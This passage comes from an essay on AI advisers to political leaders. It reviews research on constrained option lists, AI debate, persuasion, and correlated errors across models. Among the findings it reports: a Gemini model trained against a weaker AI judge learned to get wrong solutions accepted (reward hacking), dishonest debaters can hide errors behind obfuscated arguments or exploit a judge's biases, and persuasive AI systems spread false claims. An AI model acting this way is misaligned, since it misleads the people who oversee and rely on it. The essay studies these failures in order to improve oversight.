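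At the best setting, a permitted distance of around 0.1, players did 29.65 per cent better than people playing without help, on a measure based on how many tiles caught fire. They also did 2.31 per cent better than the AI playing alone, even though the AI was far better than unaided people. The players evidently noticed something the AI had missed when they chose among its highest-rated options. The gain over the AI is small, however, and may be slightly overstated if the researchers picked the best setting from the same games they used to measure the gain. It also comes from a single game, which the researchers call a toy.

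Players could not overrule the list. Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez had tested that restriction in an earlier experiment, in which 2,751 people classified images with the help of a short list of possible answers. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could also choose something else. If accuracy is all that matters, this is a reason to take away the right to amend, which was Obama's most valuable right in 2009.

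The AI and the players in the wildfire game had the same goal of saving as many tiles as possible. A leader's advisers often have different goals from his, and so might an AI system that somebody else has trained or instructed. Suppose the system ranks troop numbers by how close they are to 60 and shows the leader everything from 50 to 70. If his ideal is 30, he will choose 50. The range is wide, and he does better than if he were offered 60 or nothing, but the system still has most of the influence over the result.

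Straitouri and colleagues chose the list length that produced the best score, so they gave choice no value of its own. If the AI improved until people could no longer add anything, the same method would tend to shrink the list to a single option. People could lose their remaining control even as measured performance rose at every step.

A government could test for this without giving up the benefits. If a leader keeps choosing from the edge of the permitted range, the list is probably excluding what he wants, and he should see the options outside that range. The wildfire system adds a small random boost to the scores of all options except the best, so an option near the cut-off appears only some of the time. Researchers could use the same method to measure the effect in a trial of an AI adviser, recording how often people choose an option that the list would normally have left out. Where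 the leader's aims may differ from the system's, they would have to ask him how well each result served him, because the system's own score would count his agreement with it as success.

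## Two AI systems argue and a person decides

A leader with a good list of options still has to work out which claims about them are true. If he asks one AI system, he may have no way of catching its mistakes. In AI debate, a second system has the job of catching them. The two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who then decides.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

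In one example, two systems called Alice and Bob are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped after Alice's objection, they would have wrongly ruled out Bali. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard a single line of argument, which is much shorter than a full comparison of Alaska and Bali.

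The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the primes below a million. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures has to be false. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. A judge who could not have counted all the primes can check whether that number is prime. In theory, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

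Bob can do this only if he knows which half is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides an error so well that the opponent can only guess where it is. The opponent may then know the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge why.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with an AI judge that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge correctly identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time.

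Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train AI systems. After training, people could ask for an answer without holding a debate. A leader who listens to a debate before deciding is using it differently, and the debate has to work with him as the judge.

### Why researchers compare it with consultancy

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can usually question the system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in this position, so consultancy is the natural comparison for debate. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, but a leader's adviser should be right more often than that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that consultancy can look worse than it should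 when a model has to defend an answer it would not have given.

Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not significantly improve people's accuracy on questions about a long text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let debaters quote from a text that the judge could not see. Debate worked when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results from AI debaters with a similar hidden text, and non-expert human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no hidden text, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters fetching evidence for the judge, which a good researcher could also do.

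### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking aerosols. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, citing sources, and the judges could question it over three rounds. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after the sessions.

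| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Judges ended up 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' advantage was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates.

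Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right, though still not a good one. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who was always 50 per cent confident would have scored 0.25.

The results also allow an estimate of how bad an adviser has to be before debate is worth having. Judges were right in about 84 per cent of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37 per cent where it argued for a falsehood. If they had responded in the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, they would have been more accurate with it than with a debate. A leader with an excellent adviser may therefore make slightly worse decisions by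 holding debates, just as keeping control can lower the quality of decisions in Aghion and Tirole's model. But he can safely skip the debate only if he knows that the adviser is excellent, which is hard for him to judge.

### Carro and colleagues' experiments

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which most people have only weak opinions. They wrote a true statement and a plausible false one for each of 100 questions about science and technology. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them and lost interest.

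Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. People chose a statement, read the debate and chose again, giving their confidence each time. The researchers analysed 507 people's judgements across five experiments and reanalysed some of the answers as if groups of three had voted. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Procedure | Before | After | Significant change? |
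|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | No |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 | No |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0 | 62.2 | No |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5 | 57.1 | No |
| Debate, then majority vote of three | 43.1 | 62.5 | Yes |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | Yes |

Of the 92 people in the basic debate experiment, 19 went from a wrong answer to a right one and only 4 went the other way. Consultancy, which uses a single AI adviser, changed more minds but did not improve accuracy. Of 80 people, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than debate produced. A leader who consults a single AI adviser could therefore become much more confident without being better informed.

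These results are encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin. People who saw debates also started 10 points below those who saw a consultant, so they had more errors to correct. They finished about nine points ahead, but in groups this small that gap could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also claim that a debate helps people answer related questions. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on the related questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues point out that people did about as well on these questions as on the ones debated, but the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better. A leader should therefore not assume that a debate on one question has prepared him for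 related ones.

Carro and colleagues got the best result from weighted voting, in which they combined the answers of people who had judged the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and gave more weight to the confident ones. When people actually discussed a debate with one another, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 per cent just after the debate to 62.2 per cent after the discussion. A leader who wanted to use this could have three aides read a debate separately and send him their verdicts before they talked. He would still have to make the decision himself rather than simply ratify the majority's answer.

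### Handing the judging to an AI aide

A busy leader might have an AI aide read the debate and tell him who won. Most of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments gained little from debate, and some did worse. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

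The researchers also told the models to hold a general belief about each topic, which was false half the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by about 7 and 10 points, while the other leading models hardly changed. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. AI judges did better in the study by Rahman and colleagues. When given the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants, GPT-4o reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for the participants.

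The better AI judges were far more accurate than Carro and colleagues' human participants even before the debate, probably because they had learned the facts in training. On questions like these, a leader would get better answers by asking GPT-5.2 than by reading the debate himself. But he would then be relying on one system, as in consultancy, and the debate could not help him notice that system's errors if he had not read it.

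### Can debaters exploit the judge?

An AI debater may win more easily by exploiting a judge's biases than by being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that anchored the judge. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2, though none of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. They rewrote arguments for true and false accusations alike, so a liar could benefit as much as an honest debater.

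Debate was at a disadvantage in this test because Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not do its job of pointing out that the jargon was empty or the reasoning bad. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The size of the effect could be quite different in a live debate.

The problem would be worse if systems learned such tricks by themselves, since training rewards whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. Trained alone, the model learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7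 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic.

This is a good reply to the objection, but the critic needed restraining too. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them. A leader can easily impose a word limit, but it is unclear how well it would protect a person judging a policy, because the judge in these trials was an AI system and the problems had checkable answers.

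### Does debate help only an ignorant judge?

Another objection is that debate is useful only when the debaters know something that the judge does not. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming and logic problems. One AI system proposed an answer, a second, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker one judged. The critic helped in three of the five model combinations tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's opinion. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

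An overloaded leader usually does know less than his advisers, so the objection may matter little on technical facts. He has more difficulty checking what they say, which takes time and some knowledge. Encouragingly, Elasky and colleagues found that judges did as well after a single critique as after further rounds of rebuttal. If the same holds for people, a leader could get most of the benefit from one proposal and one independent critique, which he is more likely to read than six speeches.

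### Two very persuasive advisers

AI persuasion may also overcome a leader's judgement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. They also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

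AI systems seem to win arguments by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters the researchers had coached, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making more false claims. Most of the effect faded within five to ten months, but leaders have usually made their decision by then.

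The obvious defence against a persuasive AI system is an equally persuasive one on the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, so their results don't show whether two would cancel out. The debate experiments partly answer this question. Rahman's and Carro's teams each used one model for both sides, so neither side was more skilful, and judges on the whole moved towards the truth. Accuracy would not have changed if the two sides had cancelled out, so being right seems to give a debater some advantage even against an equally skilled opponent.

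However, even when two systems are equally skilled, the one that argues for what a leader already thinks has an advantage. When Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for a falsehood that the judge already believed, the judge was still wrong at the end of 81 per cent of sessions. It persuaded judges who had started out right to accept a falsehood in only 51 per cent of sessions.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when both sides have the best AI, the companies supplying it could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If both sides use copies of the same model, both copies may also leave out the same fact, and then neither will correct the other.

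Two persuaders could also cancel each other out without helping the leader decide. If each makes 37 claims and disputes the other's, the leader has 74 claims and both sides' accusations to sort through, and may fall back on what he thought before. The 100-word limit on turns in Carro and colleagues' debates may have prevented this. Researchers could test this by running the same debates with and without the limit and comparing how often judges reach the right answer.

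### When there is no answer to look up

All of these accuracy tests use questions with known answers, and most give each side a fixed position. A leader's hardest choices seldom have either feature. In July 1965 George Ball and Robert McNamara disagreed largely about whether the United States would lose in Vietnam. Two AI systems could have corrected each other on the French army's record there, but neither could have refuted a forecast the way Bob refutes a false count of primes. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters who combine several pieces of weak evidence should state their confidence in each, so the opponent can attack any overstatement. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

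They also accept that people can reasonably doubt whether debate works for complex moral questions. A debater can show a leader that a policy will have consequences he overlooked, but it cannot prove to him how many lives national prestige is worth.

Someone also has to write the question, and in these experiments the researchers did. If an official asks whether to send 60,000 troops or none, two systems can debate well without either suggesting 30,000. The 2018 proposal is better in this respect because the debaters choose their own answers. A leader could also invite them to dispute the question itself.

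AI debate helps most with checking claims, because each system has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. The leader still needs sources that he or his staff can verify, since a refutation can be as false as the claim it attacks. Fixed positions also keep the systems disagreeing until he chooses, but a system that has to object to every plan is a permanent devil's advocate, and he learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposal, so its objections were more informative.

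An AI system should be easier to overrule than a cabinet secretary, who has prestige to lose, unless the system is presenting a department's case. But the people in these experiments could only pick one of two answers. They could not amend either answer, as Obama amended his generals' plan in 2009, so the results do not show whether debate helps anyone improve a proposal. They also could not reject both. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question cannot be settled, and win by justifying that claim. A leader would need to be able to reach that conclusion too, early enough to ask for something else before the deadline.

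## Panels of AI advisers and the errors they share

Instead of having two AI systems argue opposite sides, a leader could put the same question to several systems and treat their agreement as a sign that the advice is sound. This takes the leader less time than reading a debate, but it works only if the systems tend to make different mistakes.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person with a given census profile earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. For each case, participants gave their own answer, read each adviser's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again.

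The comparison of panel sizes used 260 of these people, each with one, three or five advisers. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 per cent. The participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time on average.

People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64 to 68 per cent. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78 per cent of the time with three advisers and 84 per cent with five. The advisers had learned from the same data, so a majority vote would have been right less often, but people still got no measurable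 benefit from the fourth and fifth opinions.

### Giving up a right answer

A panel can make someone abandon a correct judgement. Tsuchiya and Baba measured how often people kept a correct first answer when most of the advisers were wrong. A score of 1 means that people always kept it, and 0 means that they always gave way. A second score measures how often people switched when their first answer was wrong and most of the advisers were right. The table shows both scores for panels of three.

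| Task | Kept a right answer: advisers unanimous | Kept a right answer: one dissented | Switched to right advice: advisers unanimous | Switched to right advice: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Reoffending | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Dating | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

On the income task, people facing three wrong advisers kept their own right answer only about a fifth of the time. When one adviser disagreed with the other two, they kept it three-fifths of the time. But a dissenter also made people much less likely to accept good advice. Dissent seems to have made people rely less on the panel in general, without making them better at telling when it was wrong. People who had at first disagreed with the majority on the income task ended up right 57 per cent of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 51 per cent when they were split.

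The researchers did not control when advisers dissented. Cases that split the advisers were probably harder, which could explain part of the difference. Each adviser was wrong on only 15 cases, so all three were wrong together on at most 15, and each person's score for keeping a right answer is based on few decisions.

Panels of five improved accuracy on all three tasks when they split four to one, but made no significant difference on any task when they split three to two. On the income task, people's confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6 after they read advice split three to two. This drop makes sense because, if advisers are equally accurate and independent, a three-to-two majority is worth no more than one adviser's opinion, yet the reader has five explanations to read.

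Participants also rated how far they had made the decisions on their own initiative. On the income task, the average rating was 3.87 out of 6 with one adviser, 3.14 with three and 4.21 with five. This was the only significant difference among ten questions on three tasks, so it could easily be chance and is weak evidence that a panel of three reduces people's sense of control.

### Why people go along with a panel

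Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow a group because they think it is probably right, from normative conformity, in which they follow it to avoid the discomfort of standing apart. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a unanimous group's plainly wrong answer in 37 per cent of trials.

The first reason seems to explain more of what happened with the AI panels. Participants reported little pressure from the advisers, with averages never above 1.6 out of 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave 88 more people panels of three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational manner, which might be expected to increase social pressure, but neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly. Some participants did feel pressure, and one wrote that when the advisers formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

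It is sensible to follow a panel because it is probably right, and the participants' advisers were more reliable when they agreed. People may also defer less when a question has no right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study in which people discussing social issues with several AI agents did not treat the agents' agreement as a sign of reliability. A panel's forecast may therefore sway a leader more easily than its views on what is worth fighting for.

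The advisers in this experiment were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions. GPT-4o only wrote their explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba drew each panel from 30 or more trees that were equally accurate but differed in their predictions for individual cases. A leader who consults three commercial AI systems has no such assurance that they will differ.

### How often real models make the same mistake

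In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers. In one set, with 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead models that have nothing else in common.

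More accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for developer. In the set of 71, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement on wrong answers was about 13 percentage points higher. Having the same developer added only 2 points. In the larger set, the increases were about 5 points for accuracy and 7 for having the same developer. If a leader upgrades all his advisers, they may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

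Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and simulated employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. Even with 20 employers, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Many of those rejected were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. But the result suggests that if one model leaves a proposal off a leader's list of options, other models may leave it off too.

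Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts, which are closer to what a leader needs. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

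These are older models, and the high correlation does not by itself show that they share false beliefs. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who reasonably called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave roughly 50 per cent for every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never read the same source. Spiro took the range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people from earlier research and did not measure it on his own questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. The 0.77 still helps show what a leader gains by averaging the three forecasts, because averaging cannot remove an error they all make, whatever its cause.

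### How many independent advisers is a panel worth?

Suppose n advisers are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If each adviser's error has variance V, their average has an error variance of V(1+(n−1)r)/n. With m fully independent advisers it would be V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

m = n/(1+(n−1)r)

With three advisers and r at 0.77, this is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. With r at 0.2, a value within the range Spiro cites for people, it is 3/1.4, or about 2.1.

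| Number of advisers | Effective number if r = 0.2 | Effective number if r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Upper limit | 5 | 1.3 |

At the higher correlation, adding advisers does almost nothing to improve the averaged estimate. Spiro puts the effective size of his panel of three at about 1.3, which by this formula is the most that any number of such advisers could reach. The formula covers only random errors in the averaged estimate, not a bias that all the advisers share, such as the models' tendency to overestimate the chance of a yes. It also doesn't measure the value of the advisers' reasons. Even if two advisers give nearly identical forecasts, the second may mention a fact that the first left out.

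### When unanimous advice is wrong

Shared errors also affect how strongly agreement among advisers indicates that they are right. Take three advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. Suppose that with probability r a shared factor leads them all to the same answer, and that otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then r. The table uses the same values as before, though Spiro's 0.77 comes from probability forecasts and is only an illustration here.

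| r | Advisers unanimous | Advisers unanimous and wrong | Chance that unanimous advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 3% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 8% | 84% |
| 0.77 | 86% | 24% | 72% |

A leader is right to give weight to agreement among independent advisers. At the highest correlation, he would hear dissent on only 14 per cent of questions, compared with 63 per cent if the advisers were independent, and the panel's unanimous advice is hardly more reliable than one adviser's.

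This combination is dangerous because people defer most when advisers are unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave up most of their right answers on the income task when all three advisers were wrong. In this example, that happens about nine times as often with highly correlated advisers as with independent ones. Even a careful leader can make this mistake by assuming that three systems provide three independent opinions. Eisenhower avoided a similar mistake over the cost of the Solarium strategies because he knew enough to disagree.

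The leader may also start with the same mistake as his advisers. Spiro found that before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This is suggestive at best, because Spiro had only five topics and the resemblance disappeared in the later data. But models learn from the same public record that leaders and their staff read. If they pick up a common misconception from it, the panel will confirm what the leader already thinks.

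Someone who wants to influence the decision-maker could exploit this. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that AI agents are easy to copy, so a few people could create an "artificial majority". An official could give five copies of one model different names and job titles, then present their agreement as the view of five experts. Whoever chooses the panel can therefore have much of the influence of someone who writes the list of options.

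### Does a different developer help?

Choosing advisers from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), four models judged 300 factual claims from identical evidence. The researchers calculated an error consistency for each pair of models, which is 0 if the two go wrong on the same claims only as often as their accuracy would predict, and 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same claims.

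The highest score between two different models was 0.78, for Google's Gemma and the larger of two models in Alibaba's Qwen family. The two Qwen models scored only 0.52 with each other. Gemma and the larger Qwen were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

Both larger models often answered that the evidence was insufficient when professional fact-checkers and the smaller Qwen judged it sufficient. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming anyone. The smaller Qwen accepted the claim, while both larger models answered that the evidence was insufficient. A stricter reader might agree with the larger models, so some of these "errors" are differences over how much proof to require. A leader would still need to know that two of his advisers require more proof than the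 third.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a second stage that could overrule the first model's verdict. Two AI roles quoted evidence for and against the claim, a program checked the quotations, and an AI auditor decided what they showed. Using Gemma as the auditor for the larger Qwen did not make the second stage more independent. On claims that Qwen had first got wrong, the second stage was also wrong in 32 of 59 verdicts with Gemma as the auditor, and in 24 of 52 with Qwen auditing itself. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that an auditor from another company is safer.

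Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer has a small effect on whether models make the same errors. But they also found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which draws partly on Kim and colleagues' work, describes the makers and designs of models as weak guides to whether the models will fail independently.

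### Choosing advisers by their mistakes

A government could instead test candidate advisers on past questions with known answers and choose ones that make different mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues have some evidence for this. The second stage helped most when its errors were least like the first model's. It raised accuracy by 10 percentage points where the error consistency was 0.34, but by only 3 points where the consistency was 0.65. They tried only six arrangements and call the pattern "an observation and not a law". The arrangement with the largest gain improved on a weak first judge, but it got 186 claims right, the same number as the best single judge, the smaller Qwen, got alone.

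An adviser needs to be accurate as well as different from the others. Nemotron, the fourth model, had the errors least like the smaller Qwen's, but it was right on only 99 claims. A leader who chose it for its independence would often get a wrong answer. Since accurate models tend to share more errors, he may have to give up some accuracy to get an adviser that differs from the rest.

Past questions with known answers may be scarce in foreign policy, but Tieman and Markou offer a way to compare models without them. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text. Two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved shows how alike they are. They removed the part of the result that came only from how often each character appeared. They then checked whether models that differed by this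 measure also failed differently on ten separate sets of test questions.

Less similar models failed together somewhat less often. The score for shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, where 0 means no more than chance would predict, given how tempting each question's wrong answers were. When similarity was judged by the meaning of the models' responses, the scores were nearly identical, at 0.141 and 0.139. The first relationship held on all ten sets but was fairly weak, and even the least similar pairs failed together more than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou leave to later work whether choosing models this way makes a better panel.

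### Changing how the leader uses the panel

Keeping the panel small is the easiest change, and Tsuchiya and Baba's results support it. People got whatever benefit there was from three advisers, and increasing the number to five gave them more to read without helping them further. With real models, even the second and third advisers may add little.

A leader could also write down his own answer before he sees the advice, which would at least give him a record of what the panel changed. But everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment did so, and they still abandoned most of their right answers on the income task when the advisers were unanimous. He would also need some way of checking the advice.

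An AI system that checks another may miss the mistakes they share. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' work, less accurate models scored higher than they deserved, because any answer that matched the marking model's own mistake counted as right. Asking the same system again is cheaper and can expose shaky answers, though it cannot catch a mistake that the system makes every time. Pavlíček and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen about each of 300 claims five times, with the evidence in a different order, and took a majority vote. This raised the number of right verdicts from 186 to 196. The five readings were unanimous on only 200 claims, so a leader who saw them separately would learn that the answer to the other 100 depended on the order of the evidence.

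Tsuchiya and Baba suggest highlighting minority views, or setting out the advisers' reasons so that people can compare them easily. They also suggest letting the systems debate first and showing the person a summary, but they warn that filtering out too much disagreement could make people more dependent on the advice. They did not test any of these ideas. Highlighting minority views doesn't help when all the advisers make the same error, and people could easily discount an AI assigned to dissent. Their results also suggest that more dissent would lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

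Giving the advisers different evidence may reduce their shared errors more than giving them different instructions. If all of them work from one intelligence summary, they will all repeat its mistakes. One system could work from diplomatic reporting and another from commercial data, and a human adviser could draw on contacts who appear in neither. Spiro recommends consulting people with varied perspectives. The Metaculus forecasters in his study had a Brier score of 0.084, much better than the best model's 0.161, but they could follow the news while the models had only each question and its background. A separate problem is that even accurate and independent advisers may all want something the leader does not.

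The decision-maker should also be told how often his advisers have been wrong together. Spiro proposes that forecasting platforms measure and report the real diversity of their forecasters, and an adviser's office could do the same. A report that all three systems agree would then add that they also usually agree when they are wrong. If people follow a panel mainly because they take its agreement as evidence, the warning should make them more careful. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with real language models and giving half the participants the panel's record of shared errors. The warning would be useful if those participants kept more of their own correct answers without rejecting more good advice.

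## Rival AI advisers in theory: when competition protects the user

Even accurate advisers who make different mistakes can mislead a leader because they want something he does not. Economists and political scientists have modeled what such advisers will tell him. In some models, a biased adviser is more useful than a neutral one. In a recent model of AI advisers, several biased systems together can serve a user as well as one that fully shares her aims.

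### What a biased adviser can tell a leader

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek advice that favours what he already believes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a president gives a military operation an 80 per cent chance of success and will go ahead if the chance is above 50 per cent. He can consult one of three advisers. The neutral adviser judges correctly three times out of four. The hawk recommends 95 per cent of the operations that would succeed and 70 per cent of those that would fail. The dove recommends only 30 per cent of those that would succeed and 5 per cent of those that would fail. The table shows what the president should think if his adviser opposes the operation.

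| Adviser who opposes it | Chance of success after his advice | President's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | Goes ahead |
| Hawk | 40% | Refuses |
| Dove | 75% | Goes ahead |

Only the hawk's advice can change the president's decision. The hawk opposes one operation in ten, and six in ten of those would have failed, so the president's share of right decisions rises from 80 to 82 per cent. The other two advisers do not improve his decisions, although the neutral one would be right more often than the hawk if good and bad operations were equally common. Calvert gets this result without assuming that biased advice is cheaper or valuable in itself.

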